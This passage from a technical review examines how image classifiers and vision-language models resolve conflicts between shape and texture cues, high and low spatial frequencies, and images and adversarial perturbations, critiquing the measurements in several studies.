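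That does not mean the network found no evidence of a cat. A cat logit about 5.5 below the elephant's would be enough to produce so small a probability. One published example also cannot show what is typical. (Researchers have since recorded the confidence of vision-language models on many cue-conflict images, which a later section covers.)

### New textures on rendered objects

Style transfer makes the whole image look unnatural, which might be the only reason a network follows the texture. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used three-dimensional computer models of objects instead. They replaced the surfaces of eight objects, including mugs, lemons and teapots, with seven animal skins, such as zebra, leopard and crocodile. They rendered all 56 combinations in many poses and tested a ResNet-18 on the images.

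Changing an object's texture cut the network's accuracy by 90 to 95 per cent on images it had classified correctly with the original texture, whichever replacement was used. The new predictions usually fitted the replacement texture better than the object.

However, a fall in accuracy does not measure how many answers followed texture, because some wrong answers follow shape. Across all the skins, the network's most common answer for the pitcher was "vase", which counts as an error even though the network evidently responded to the pitcher's form. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that the classifier had to learn the shape of vases because their surfaces vary so much in the training photographs.

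The choice of skins also favoured texture. Zebra stripes and leopard spots each belong to very few ImageNet classes, whereas a wood grain or a plain glaze would suggest no particular class. Some of the shapes were also weak cues. The mug got the right label only 13.4 per cent of the time when rendered with its original surface in an easy pose on a white background, compared with 100 per cent for the lemon. The experiment shows that a distinctive texture can override an object's shape in fairly realistic pictures, but it does not measure how often ordinary textures would do so.

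### How much of the picture each cue covers

In a style-transferred image, the texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the object's shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff argue that this imbalance produces much of the preference for texture.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers drew ten simple features (three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles) and paired them to make classes, such as a triangle with a red circle. They trained a ResNet-18 on five classes at a time, then showed it images combining features from two classes and counted how often it predicted each class. The more pixels a feature covered, the more often the network predicted that feature's class. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the order of preference reversed. With pixel counts equal, they found no general preference for colour,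 shape or texture.

In the experiments described earlier, Hermann and Lampinen found that networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The later result raises the possibility that such rankings partly reflect how large each cue was in the training images. A feature also lost influence when its colour varied more from image to image, when it resembled another class's feature, or when some training images of its class lacked it.

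Wolff and Wolff then applied the idea to the original cue-conflict images, with the results in the earlier table. Painting the background white raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21 to 66 per cent. Shrinking the object raised it further. They explain that halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but cuts its textured area to a quarter. The network was the same throughout, so its shape bias depends on how much of each cue the experimenter puts in the picture, as does a model's low-frequency bias on hybrids.

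Besides changing the texture, the masking gave the object a crisp outline against white, as Wolff and Wolff acknowledge, so part of the 45-point rise may come from a stronger shape cue. Their objection also does not undermine the comparison between people and networks. People and the ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet still answered by shape when shown the same texture-filled pictures. An imbalance in the pictures can shift every score, but it cannot explain why responses to the same pictures differ.

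Geirhos and colleagues also ran a control experiment with texture-filled silhouettes, which kept the texture inside the object. The networks still leaned towards texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff reply that a silhouette lacks inner contours, such as the features of a face, which makes the shape harder to recognise. This objection does not apply to the rendered objects of Leclerc and colleagues, which kept their three-dimensional form and had the new texture only on their surfaces. ResNets of that generation therefore probably do prefer texture when it is distinctive, but the exact figure of 22 per cent means much less outside this set of images.

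### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the conflict design altogether. They point out that the textures contain colour and small pieces of shape, so a network that labels a texture made of bottles "bottle" may be recognising the individual bottles. They also note that participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

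Their alternative is to suppress one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. They chose 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. For local shape, they used a 6 × 6 grid. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations in brightness but keeps strong edges. Twenty people classified the pictures by choosing from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the untouched photographs:

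| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP image network | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The network relied more on local shape than on texture for 88 per cent of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions included zebra, corn and stone wall, for which it relied unusually little on local shape. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy when the filter removed texture, so the result for everyday photographs does not apply to every kind of image.

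The two treatments differed in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in a photograph, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the shape. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a network that keeps 80 per cent of its accuracy with half the texture still present may depend on texture a good deal. The team acknowledges that its methods reduce a cue without eliminating it.

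Shuffling also damages more than shape. The tiles in the 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so fewer than 3 per cent of the possible positions for a 33 × 33 pixel patch fall entirely within one tile. A BagNet with patches of this size does not use their arrangement, but it could still fail on these pictures because nearly every patch would contain a seam between tiles.

The team tested the effect of seams by drawing the grid lines on unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54 per cent, while shuffling reduced it to 7 per cent. Seams therefore explain a large part of the drop, but not all of it. The lines also interrupt some contours.

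A more basic problem is that removal tests and conflict tests measure different things. The earlier two-cue classifier, with a weight of 3 on the coarse cue and 7 on the fine one, answers correctly with either cue removed, so a removal test would find no loss of accuracy. But it follows the fine cue whenever the two disagree.

ResNet-50 can keep most of its accuracy without texture and still classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict. Burgert and colleagues distinguish a network's reliance on a cue from its preference between cues. Their results correct the idea that standard networks use little besides texture, but they do not show which cue determines the answer when two conflict.

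Both camps' results also suggest that the network works largely from local evidence. Geirhos and colleagues contrast local texture with global shape, and in the later experiment the standard ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle had destroyed the image's overall arrangement. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call a paw, or a bottle in a row of bottles, texture or a small shape.

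In this experiment, Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right category received a total probability above 0.5. When they counted the top answer whatever its probability, the standard ResNet-50's score on finely shuffled pictures rose from 28 to 36 per cent, so some of its right answers had a probability of 0.5 or less. Because the threshold applies only to the right category, the scores don't measure how confident the wrong answers were.

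### Showing each cue separately

Kim and colleagues argue that style transfer often fails to produce two readable cues. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images, and the participants got the shape right 78 per cent of the time but the texture only 42 per cent. The human shape bias of 95.9 per cent may therefore be partly due to people failing to identify the textures, which would also explain why participants told to pick the texture found it so hard. However, the networks did identify many of those textures, so they still differ from people in this respect.

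A second complaint is that the ratio does not show how often a network recognises either cue, so shape bias can rise when a network gets worse at textures without getting better at shapes.

The replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has 300 images in each of 20 classes, ten chosen for distinctive shapes (hourglass, iPod) and ten for distinctive textures (strawberry, cheetah). The shape pictures are white outlines on black, and the texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures, while convolutional networks averaged 46 and 63 per cent.

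For each kind of cue, the score uses the rank r of the right class among all the network's classes, averaged over N images:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A network that always ranks the right class first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. The two benchmarks can give very different pictures of the same network:

| Network | Shape bias, cue-conflict test | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
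|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50 after heavy adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 appears strongly biased towards texture on the old test and almost perfectly balanced on the new one. The most striking result is in the bottom row, for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which means training on images with small changes computed to fool the network. On the old test, this training seems to make the network follow shape. On the new one, the network recognises both cues somewhat less well than the ordinary ResNet-50 does.

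Kim and colleagues take this as a failure of the old test, because adversarial training is not designed to teach shape. But a training method can have effects it was not designed to have. The new benchmark never puts shape and texture cues in the same picture, so it cannot show which one a network would follow when they conflict. A network might become slightly worse at recognising outlines and still follow them far more often when the texture disagrees, and only the old test would detect that change.

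The scores also depend on the choice of classes. The shape score comes from hourglasses and iPods, and the texture score comes from strawberries and cheetahs, so their ratio compares different objects as well as different cues. When Kim and colleagues tried classes with less distinctive shapes and textures, their benchmark no longer detected a significant shift towards shape after training meant to encourage it. REFINED-BIAS is a better measure of whether a network can use each cue at all, but it does not replace a conflict test.

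### From texture to frequency

A cat with elephant skin differs from an ordinary cat at every frequency. Its fine wrinkles are high-frequency, its broad folds are lower, and its overall grey is the lowest. A ResNet-50 that answers "elephant" could be using any of these. The textures of manufactured objects, such as a row of large bottles, can be as coarse as the awning stripes in the first section.

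Classifying by shape does not mean relying on low frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, with a shape bias of 81 per cent, coped worse than the ordinary network with blur, which removes fine detail but leaves low frequencies. On a standard set of corrupted photographs, where a lower error score is better, it scored 88.8 under defocus blur, against 74.7 for the ordinary network. Under random pixel noise it did better, with 71.2 against 79.8. The researchers suggest that the paintings used to make Stylized-ImageNet contain an excess of high frequencies and that the network relies on sharp edges.

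The texture suppression used by Burgert and colleagues does not isolate a frequency band either. Their bilateral filter halved the high-frequency energy in the photographs, but by design it preserved strong edges, which also contain high frequencies. They also measured a Gaussian blur, which is closer to a true low-pass filter. It left 35 per cent of the texture and only 66 per cent of the shape, so removing fine detail weakens both cues, but it weakens texture more than shape.

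A more direct check would be to split the cue-conflict images at several frequency cutoffs. If a network still classified a cat with elephant texture as an elephant when given only the frequencies below 10 cycles per image, but did not classify equally blurred pictures of ordinary cats that way, then coarse parts of the texture would be enough to support the answer. Geirhos and colleagues ran their blur tests on ordinary photographs, which contain no conflict between shape and texture. The section on training covers other studies that compare networks' shape bias with the frequency bands they depend on.

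## Adversarial perturbations as conflicting fine detail

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The attacked image is the original picture plus this change, so it contains two sources of evidence, much like a hybrid. People see only the picture, while the classifier often answers as if only the perturbation were there. But an attacker designs the perturbation around the network's responses, so attacked images show what can outweigh a picture without showing what usually does.

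### Adding two photographs

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) began with sums of ordinary photographs. They gave a network picture a, picture b and the sum c = a + b, and recorded the logits for all 1,000 ImageNet classes each time. They then measured how closely the logits of the sum followed those of each source:

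$$r_{a,c}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a,L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}}$$

L_a and L_c are the lists of logits for a and c, cov is their covariance, and each σ is a standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means the sum's logits rise and fall across the classes exactly in step with those of picture a. A correlation of 0 means the two sets of logits have no linear relation. In the first example, the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with a picture of a wood rabbit and 0.19 with the other picture, and the network labelled the sum "wood rabbit".

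They repeated this with 1,000 random pairs on VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16:

| Label given to the sum | Pairs | Average of the higher correlation | Average of the lower correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label of one source | 445 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| A third label | 555 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

In 96 per cent of the 445 cases, the sum took the label of the source with the higher correlation. A measure like shape bias or low-frequency bias would leave out the other 555 pairs, where the sum took a third label. Some of those labels may be near misses, since ImageNet has many closely related classes, such as different kinds of hare and rabbit.

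The correlations help answer a question left open by the BagNet experiments, which tested whether evidence adds up across different places in an image but not within the same place. Zhang, Benz and colleagues note that the two sources' logits are almost uncorrelated with each other. If the summed image's logits were just a weighted sum of the sources' logits, the squares of the two correlations would therefore add up to 1. The reported averages and standard deviations imply about 0.68 for the 445 pairs and 0.56 for the 555, so a weighted sum fails to account for between a third and nearly half of the variation in the summed image's logits. Part of this may be due to brightness, because the sum of two photographs is brighter than either one.

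A correlation does not measure confidence. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 correlate perfectly with logits of 8, 4 and 0, but the confidence is 0.87 for the first set and 0.98 for the second.

### One perturbation for almost any picture

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network when added to most pictures. Zhang, Benz and colleagues studied patterns that push the VGG19 network towards answering "sea lion" and change no pixel by more than 10 of its 255 brightness levels. The patterns changed the network's answer on about 93 per cent of pictures, and changed it to "sea lion" on about 72 per cent.

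In their worked example, the logits of the attacked image followed those of the perturbation and had a correlation close to 0 with those of the original picture. Random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range left that correlation at 0.91. They conclude that the perturbation supplies the features and the picture acts like noise, the reverse of how people see it. A universal perturbation without a target class also dominated the picture, but less completely.

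So one source of evidence can suppress another instead of just outweighing it. If the logits from the picture and the perturbation simply added up, the picture would still affect the total even when the perturbation was stronger. For the correlation between the picture's logits and the total to fall to 0.1, the perturbation's logits would have to vary about ten times as much across the classes as the picture's. The alternative is that earlier layers removed the picture's evidence before it reached the output, in which case a dissonance score would show no conflict.

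A further experiment supports the idea that the particular picture hardly matters. The team computed universal perturbations using everyday photographs and scenes from other collections instead of the ImageNet pictures used to train the networks, and the results were almost as good. White images and random noise worked less well as backgrounds, so a perturbation apparently has to be fitted to the structure that photographs share.

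What the perturbation is evidence of also depends on the network. A pattern computed for VGG19 made that network answer "sea lion" on 76 per cent of pictures, and the closely related VGG16 on 45 per cent. It changed ResNet152's answer on 35 per cent of pictures, but to "sea lion" on only 0.01 per cent. The stripes in the tiger hybrid are evidence of a tiger for both people and networks, but this pattern is strong evidence of a sea lion for only a few networks, even though the team could make out sea-lion-like shapes in it.

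### Perturbations made for one picture

Perturbations computed for a single image behave differently. When plotted the same way, the attacked image's logits stayed close to those of the original image and had little relation to those of the perturbation alone, yet the network still gave the wrong label. Zhang, Benz and colleagues explain that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its image. They acknowledge that this violates the method's assumption that the two sources are independent.

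A picture can largely determine the logits without determining the label, because the label depends only on the top few. Suppose the 1,000 logits average 0 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the right class has a logit of 15. If an attack lowers that logit to 10 and raises another class from 5 to 12, the answer changes with a confidence of up to 0.88. The correlation with the original logits, which measures the picture's influence over the whole list, remains above 0.99 because the other 998 logits have not changed.

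The main comparison of universal and single-picture perturbations uses one photograph and one target class, with further examples in a supplement. It shows that both patterns occur, but not how often.

### Silencing in hybrid images

The same team looked for silencing in hybrids, where neither half is computed to fool anything. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021), tested VGG19 on the two components of ImageNet photographs separately, then on hybrids of randomly paired photographs. Converted to cycles per image, their results were:

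| Cutoff | Low component alone | High component alone | Hybrid, low half's class | Hybrid, high half's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16.1% | 23.1% | 0.9% | 16.0% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 31.1% | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| 8 | 6.1% | 41.8% | 0.3% | 26.5% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 53.3% | 0.2% | 34.3% |

At a cutoff of 12, the classifier has similar accuracy on the low-frequency and high-frequency components when each is shown alone. When they are combined in a hybrid, the low-frequency component loses about 95 per cent of its correct answers and the high-frequency component loses about 31 per cent. This is better evidence that fine detail dominates than the spider photographs described earlier, because the two components come from different pictures and the scores for each alone are known. However, 83 per cent of the answers for the hybrids match neither source picture, and the table does not include confidences.

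All four cutoffs are low, however, so the coarse half is always heavily blurred. Borji's curves suggest that it would determine the classifier's answer once it contained more detail.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues also traced where in the network an image's evidence disappears when they add a universal perturbation. For 100 images, they compared each layer's response to the original with its response to the perturbed version, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of activity and 0 an unrelated one. At the sixth convolutional layer, the similarity was about 0.9 for images rich in fine detail and about 0 for images with little, so the original evidence in the second group was already gone partway through the network.

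Fine detail in the picture seems to compete with fine detail in the perturbation. A universal perturbation aimed at "red panda" succeeded on all pictures from the least resistant classes, such as white washbasins, but on only about 40 per cent of those from the most resistant classes, which have repeated patterns such as peacock feathers.

The team also ranked all 1,000 classes by attack success and by how widely their frequencies are spread, and reported a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the two rankings. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether they subtracted the average rank first. If they did, 0.68 is a strong correlation, but if they used the raw ranks, even two unrelated rankings would have a similarity of about 0.75.

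### Blurring an attacked image

Zhang, Luo and colleagues, whose band-removal results appeared earlier, also attacked photographs and plotted the networks' confidence as they raised a filter's cutoff to let in higher frequencies. The networks classified the attacked images correctly from the low frequencies alone. They stopped choosing the correct class as higher frequencies were added, and they misclassified the full image. The researchers conclude that low-frequency features withstand attacks, but disturbed high-frequency features determine the final answer.

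The curves come from very few pictures. The main figure has six panels covering three ImageNet classes, and the researchers chose pictures with stable low-frequency features. In the usual numbering, the classes are the dhole (a wild dog), the proboscis monkey and the rock beauty (a reef fish). Another plot shows the same pattern for one photograph on three networks. Low-frequency features were also more stable in a separate test of MobileNetV3-Large, which measured accuracy instead of confidence.

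Each panel compares attacks on all frequencies with attacks confined to 0–15, 55–70 or 105–120 cycles per image. For the two higher bands, the recovery at low cutoffs is guaranteed. A filter that keeps only frequencies up to 30 completely removes a perturbation at 55–70, leaving the same blurred image that filtering the original photograph would produce. The recovery therefore shows that the network could classify the blurred image, but it doesn't show that the network's low-frequency features resisted the attack.

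The attack on 0–15 is more informative because the version used for these curves keeps the perturbation within its band, so all the detail above 15 is genuine. If the network classifies the coarse part correctly but gets the full image wrong, the error must come from combining genuine fine detail with a slightly altered layout, not from altered fine detail. This fits the researchers' other conclusion, that the network fails to integrate the two bands, better than it fits the claim that disturbed fine detail takes over.

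An attack on all frequencies may also lose its effect under blur simply because the perturbation was fitted to the unblurred picture, and blurring changes both. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that perturbations made for a single picture depend on how they combine with that picture, so they may fail once either changes.

A fall in confidence in the right class also does not show how confident the classifier was in its wrong answer. The right class could drop to 5 per cent while another class rises to 95 per cent, or while 19 other classes get 5 per cent each. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe adversarial errors in general as highly confident, but measuring how often blurred and unblurred versions produce confident errors would require a count over many pictures.

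### Are adversarial perturbations a high-frequency phenomenon?

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial perturbations always consist of fine detail. If perturbations did, they would be a direct case of high-frequency evidence overruling low-frequency evidence. Researchers disagree partly because some measure which frequencies a perturbation contains, while others measure which frequencies an attack must use to succeed.

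Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added stripe patterns of fixed strength to test pictures, one pattern at a time, and mapped the error rate for each. Ordinary networks were sensitive to everything except the lowest frequencies, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some patterns raised the error rate on ImageNet above 90 per cent, though the content of the pictures was still recognisable. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so a pattern of fixed strength is a smaller proportional change there, which may explain part of the difference in sensitivity.

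Yin and colleagues found that perturbations computed for normally trained networks tend to be high-frequency. But they concluded that adversarial examples are not strictly a high-frequency phenomenon, because adversarial training shifts the perturbations towards low frequencies.

They also showed that frequency content does not fully describe a disturbance. They trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as artificial fog. This network was less accurate than an ordinary one on images with the fog itself. In the thickest fog, its accuracy was 46 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the ordinary network.

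Zhang, Benz and colleagues claim that the success of universal perturbations on most images is "strictly" a high-frequency phenomenon. When they removed all frequencies below 30 cycles per image from the perturbation, it still fooled VGG19 on 90.1 per cent of images, compared with 94.4 per cent without the filter. Forcing the perturbation to be smooth reduced its success. They see no contradiction with Yin and colleagues, who mainly discuss perturbations made for single images.

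They attribute the success of universal perturbations to the network's high sensitivity to fine detail, which their hybrid tests also showed. They give a different reason for the importance of high frequencies in a related task, where they trained one network to hide a secret picture inside another picture and a second network to recover it. The hidden signal consisted mostly of high frequencies, and they suggest that this helps the second network distinguish it from the mostly low-frequency cover photograph. The average error in the recovered picture was 1.85 brightness levels when the cover was a flat colour, 3.52 when it was a photograph and 98.33 when it was random noise, which contains a lot of high-frequency detail. "Strictly" is too strong for the attack results, which show that low frequencies are unnecessary and less effective, but not that they have no effect.

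Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequencies that matter most to an attack depend on the dataset. In ordinary networks, these frequencies were high for CIFAR-10 but low to middle for ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version with smaller pictures. The pattern held for a second network design, a different limit on the size of the perturbation, and ImageNet pictures shrunk to smaller sizes. In their view, many researchers had mistaken a property of CIFAR-10 for a general rule.

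Part of the disagreement is about where high frequencies begin. Maiya and colleagues use 64 frequencies, as in the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG compression, and call roughly the first half low. In an image 224 pixels wide, each frequency step in a block adds 14 cycles per image, so their low half includes vertical and horizontal stripes at 84 cycles per image. A perturbation with nothing below 30 cycles per image counts as high-frequency in the study of universal perturbations, but much of it could be low-frequency by Maiya and colleagues' definition.

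Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations also depend on the network. They compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained only on low-frequency components, and perturbations computed for the second were more concentrated in the low frequencies. They also filtered perturbations before adding them to pictures. The high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, while the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, but its pictures are the same size as CIFAR-10's, so picture size cannot explain the difference between datasets.

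They propose that an attack exploits whatever frequencies the network is sensitive to. The two-cue classifier illustrates this, because the most damaging change of a given size to a weighted sum is proportional to the weights. With a weight of 3 on the coarse cue and 7 on the fine one, 49/58 of the perturbation's energy, or 84 per cent, goes into the fine cue. Swapping the weights would put that share into the coarse cue instead. The frequencies in a perturbation therefore roughly indicate how the network weights its cues, rather than a property of attacks in general.

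Results from Zhang, Luo and colleagues suggest that changing almost any single frequency band is enough to mislead a classifier on ImageNet. A standard network classified 73.2 per cent of photographs correctly. An attack confined to 0–15 cycles reduced this to 17.5 per cent, and attacks confined to any one of the seven bands from 15 to 120 cycles reduced it to between 3.0 and 6.8 per cent. The attacks were not perfectly confined to their bands, because a step in the calculation spreads some of the change into other frequencies.

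Relying on coarse layout does not protect a network either. The low-frequency ResNet-18 of Huang and colleagues correctly classified 92 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures but only 0.05 per cent of attacked ones. Zhang, Luo and colleagues retrained a network on frequencies up to 10. Its accuracy fell from 52 per cent to 0 when they attacked only the frequencies above 10, which were absent from its training data.

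Training gave that network no opportunity to learn what fine detail means and no reason to learn to ignore it. In the two-cue classifier, if the fine cue is always 0 during training, its weight stays at its initial value. A perturbation can therefore outweigh the picture without containing anything the network has learned to associate with a class.

### Pictures that change class when they shrink

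Shrinking an image removes its fine detail, so it can change which evidence a classifier follows. In *Resolution Attack*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that show one subject at full size and a dog when small. They call this an attack, but the pictures are closer to hybrid images, since they contain no small hidden change and people also see the dog in the small version.

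The team generated 1,000 pictures, 512 pixels wide, in which the large subject was one the classifiers knew, such as a lion, a shoe or a guitar. They then reduced the pictures to 64 pixels, which leaves at most 32 cycles across the width. The table gives the share of pictures for which each model named the intended subject:

| Model | Large subject, 512 pixels | Dog, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.5% | 71.8% |
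| InceptionV3 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| EfficientNet | 89.6% | 67.3% |
| CLIP | 92.1% | 34.9% |
| LLaVA 1.5 (vision-language model) | 71.8% | 68.9% |

For ResNet-50, the two shares add up to 140.3 per cent, so its answer must have switched from the large subject to the dog on at least 40 per cent of the pictures. For EfficientNet, the minimum is 57 per cent. Yu and colleagues also report a share of pictures with both answers as intended, but their figure for ResNet-50, 71.4 per cent, cannot be that share, because only 68.5 per cent of the pictures had the intended answer at full size. It may instead be the share of switches among the pictures that the network classified as intended at full size.

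Neither answer is strictly wrong, since both subjects are in the picture. But a website or camera system may shrink an image before classifying it, and a user who sees the original has no sign that a different subject dominates the version the classifier received. The study does not report confidence scores, so it does not show whether they could be used to detect the problem.

The small subject was always a dog, which makes the right-hand column hard to interpret. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so a network may label many blurred animals as dogs. Shrinking ordinary photographs of lions and monkeys to 64 pixels would show how often the networks mislabel them as dogs.

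## Vision-language models facing two readings of one image

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a language model writes the answer from those vectors and the user's question. Either part can lose one of two conflicting readings. Unlike a classifier's label, the answer can name both readings or deny that a second one exists.

### Near-binary answers

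Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision-language models on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, such as the cat with elephant skin. The models were told to choose from 16 lettered options and answer with only the letter. Most had a shape bias between 53 and 74 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 96 per cent for people.

For three open models from 2024 (LLaVA-NeXT 7B, InternVL-Chat 1.1 and MoE-LLaVA-Phi2), the team could also convert the logits of the option letters into a confidence for each option. The confidences for the shape and texture options were usually close to 0 or 1.

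A model can have a confidence near 1 without having ignored the other cue, because softmax reflects only the gap between the logits. The second most likely answer is better evidence of whether the model ignored it. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the second most likely letter did not match the conflicting cue in 70.7 per cent of cases, and only 17.7 per cent of the top-two pairs contained both shape and texture. The remaining 12 per cent or so are presumably images where the top answer matched neither cue and the second matched one.

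Some evidence for the losing cue reaches the model's output, so Gavrikov and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the model effectively disregards it. LLaVA-NeXT 7B's answer matched one of the two cues on 82.6 per cent of the images, which means the runner-up was the other cue on about 21 per cent of those. A runner-up picked at random from the 15 remaining options would be the other cue only 7 per cent of the time. Still, the losing cue usually ranks below a class that is not in the picture.

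The other 17.4 per cent of answers matched neither cue. The published confidences cover only the shape and texture options, so they don't show how certain the model was of these answers. If the model was as certain of them as of the rest, it was overconfident even when either cue counts as correct, because its confidence was near 1 and its accuracy was 0.83.

### Encoder or language model

Gavrikov and colleagues argue that the loss occurs in the language model. They first compare each vision-language model with its own encoder, which can classify an image by finding the category name whose vector is closest to the image's. The full model's shape bias differed from its encoder's by −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points, so the language model must have changed some decisions.

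It is less clear how many decisions the language model changed. The team measured error consistency between each model and its encoder, which is 1 when two systems make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 when their mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts. The highest value was 0.787, for InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, which they interpret as leaving at least 20 per cent of decisions open to the language model. But because the measure corrects for chance, this value means that the model and its encoder agreed on whether to answer by shape on about 89 per cent of the images. The shape bias of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, one of the models with near-binary confidence, differed from its encoder's by only 0.2 points.

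Changing the prompt provides better evidence that the encoder's output contains both shape and texture. The encoder never sees the question, so if a new question switches the answer from one to the other, both must have been in the output. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68 per cent with the neutral question. The automatic prompt search that the team also used on its hybrids found prompts that lowered this to 49 per cent and others that raised it to 72 per cent, with little change in accuracy. Handwritten prompts such as "Identify the primary texture in the image" also shifted the bias, though asking for the shape often changed little, since the models already favoured it.

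The gap between the two logits has to move by about 9 for an answer to switch from 99 per cent confidence in shape to 99 per cent in texture. The team did not measure confidence under the altered prompts, so the switches may have come mainly from the few images where the model was undecided. The automatic search also found and scored prompts on the same images, so its best results may not carry over to new ones.

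Prompts affected shape bias much less than changes to the picture did. Adding noise raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias to 89.5 per cent, and shuffling small tiles of the picture lowered it to 8.4 per cent. People still had a shape bias of about 70 per cent when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape.

Prompt wording made little difference on the frequency hybrids described earlier, but *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (2024) reports that it had significant effects on bistable pictures, which have two readings that a viewer cannot see at the same time. Most of the twelve models tested preferred one reading of the 29 pictures, though different questions or synonyms for the labels changed which reading they gave.

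Another comparison by Gavrikov and colleagues also suggests that the language model plays a part. LLaVA 1.5 7B is trained in two stages. The encoder stays the same in both, and only the second changes the language model's own weights. The share of its descriptions of the cue-conflict images that mentioned more than one of the 16 categories fell from 14.5 per cent after the first stage to 7.0 per cent after the second. However, the average description also shrank from 144 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 12, which left less room to mention a second object.

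The encoder may still discard evidence before the language model can use it. In *HAFI-VLM*, Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how three encoders divide their signal among low, middle and high frequencies at each layer. The division hardly changed across six sets of test images or after they fine-tuned an encoder on a text-reading task. They argue that an encoder with such a fixed division may weaken the frequencies needed to answer a particular question, and that the language model cannot recover the lost information.

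Cui and colleagues measured frequencies across the grid of image patches, which misses any fine detail that the encoder stores inside a single patch's vector. But when they gave LLaVA 1.5 a separate frequency pathway and adapted part of its language model to it, accuracy on questions about text in photographs rose to 68.5 per cent, against 64.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. They did not test conflicting images. Their results are compatible with the prompt experiments. The language model resolves the conflict when both cues reach it, but some cues may never reach it.

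### A single letter as the answer

Confidence in these experiments is the probability that the model's next symbol is a particular letter. The prompt has no letter for "both", "neither" or "not sure". Suppose a model finds strong evidence for a cat and slightly weaker evidence for an elephant. If its training rewarded it for giving the single best letter, it can still put nearly all the probability on "H. cat". Letter probabilities near 0 or 1 may therefore exaggerate how certain the model is about the picture, but Gavrikov and colleagues did not compare them with another measure of certainty.

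They did let the models write freely, asking for a short description of each image. LLaVA-NeXT 7B mentioned exactly one of the 16 categories in 55.5 per cent of its descriptions, none in 39.5 per cent and more than one in only 5 per cent. Across all the models, about 8 per cent of descriptions mentioned more than one category and 32 per cent mentioned none. So the letter format was not hiding many answers that named both cues. It was hiding descriptions that named neither, because the prompt made the model choose a category for every image. (A separate language model did the counting and may have overlooked some objects.)

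Measuring confidence requires access to the logits and a model that reliably answers with a single letter, so the study has no confidence figures for the commercial models it tested: GPT-4V, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and two Qwen models. GPT-4V also declined to answer about 10 per cent of the lettered questions. All four models are now several generations old.

### Pictures hidden in the coarse layout of a scene

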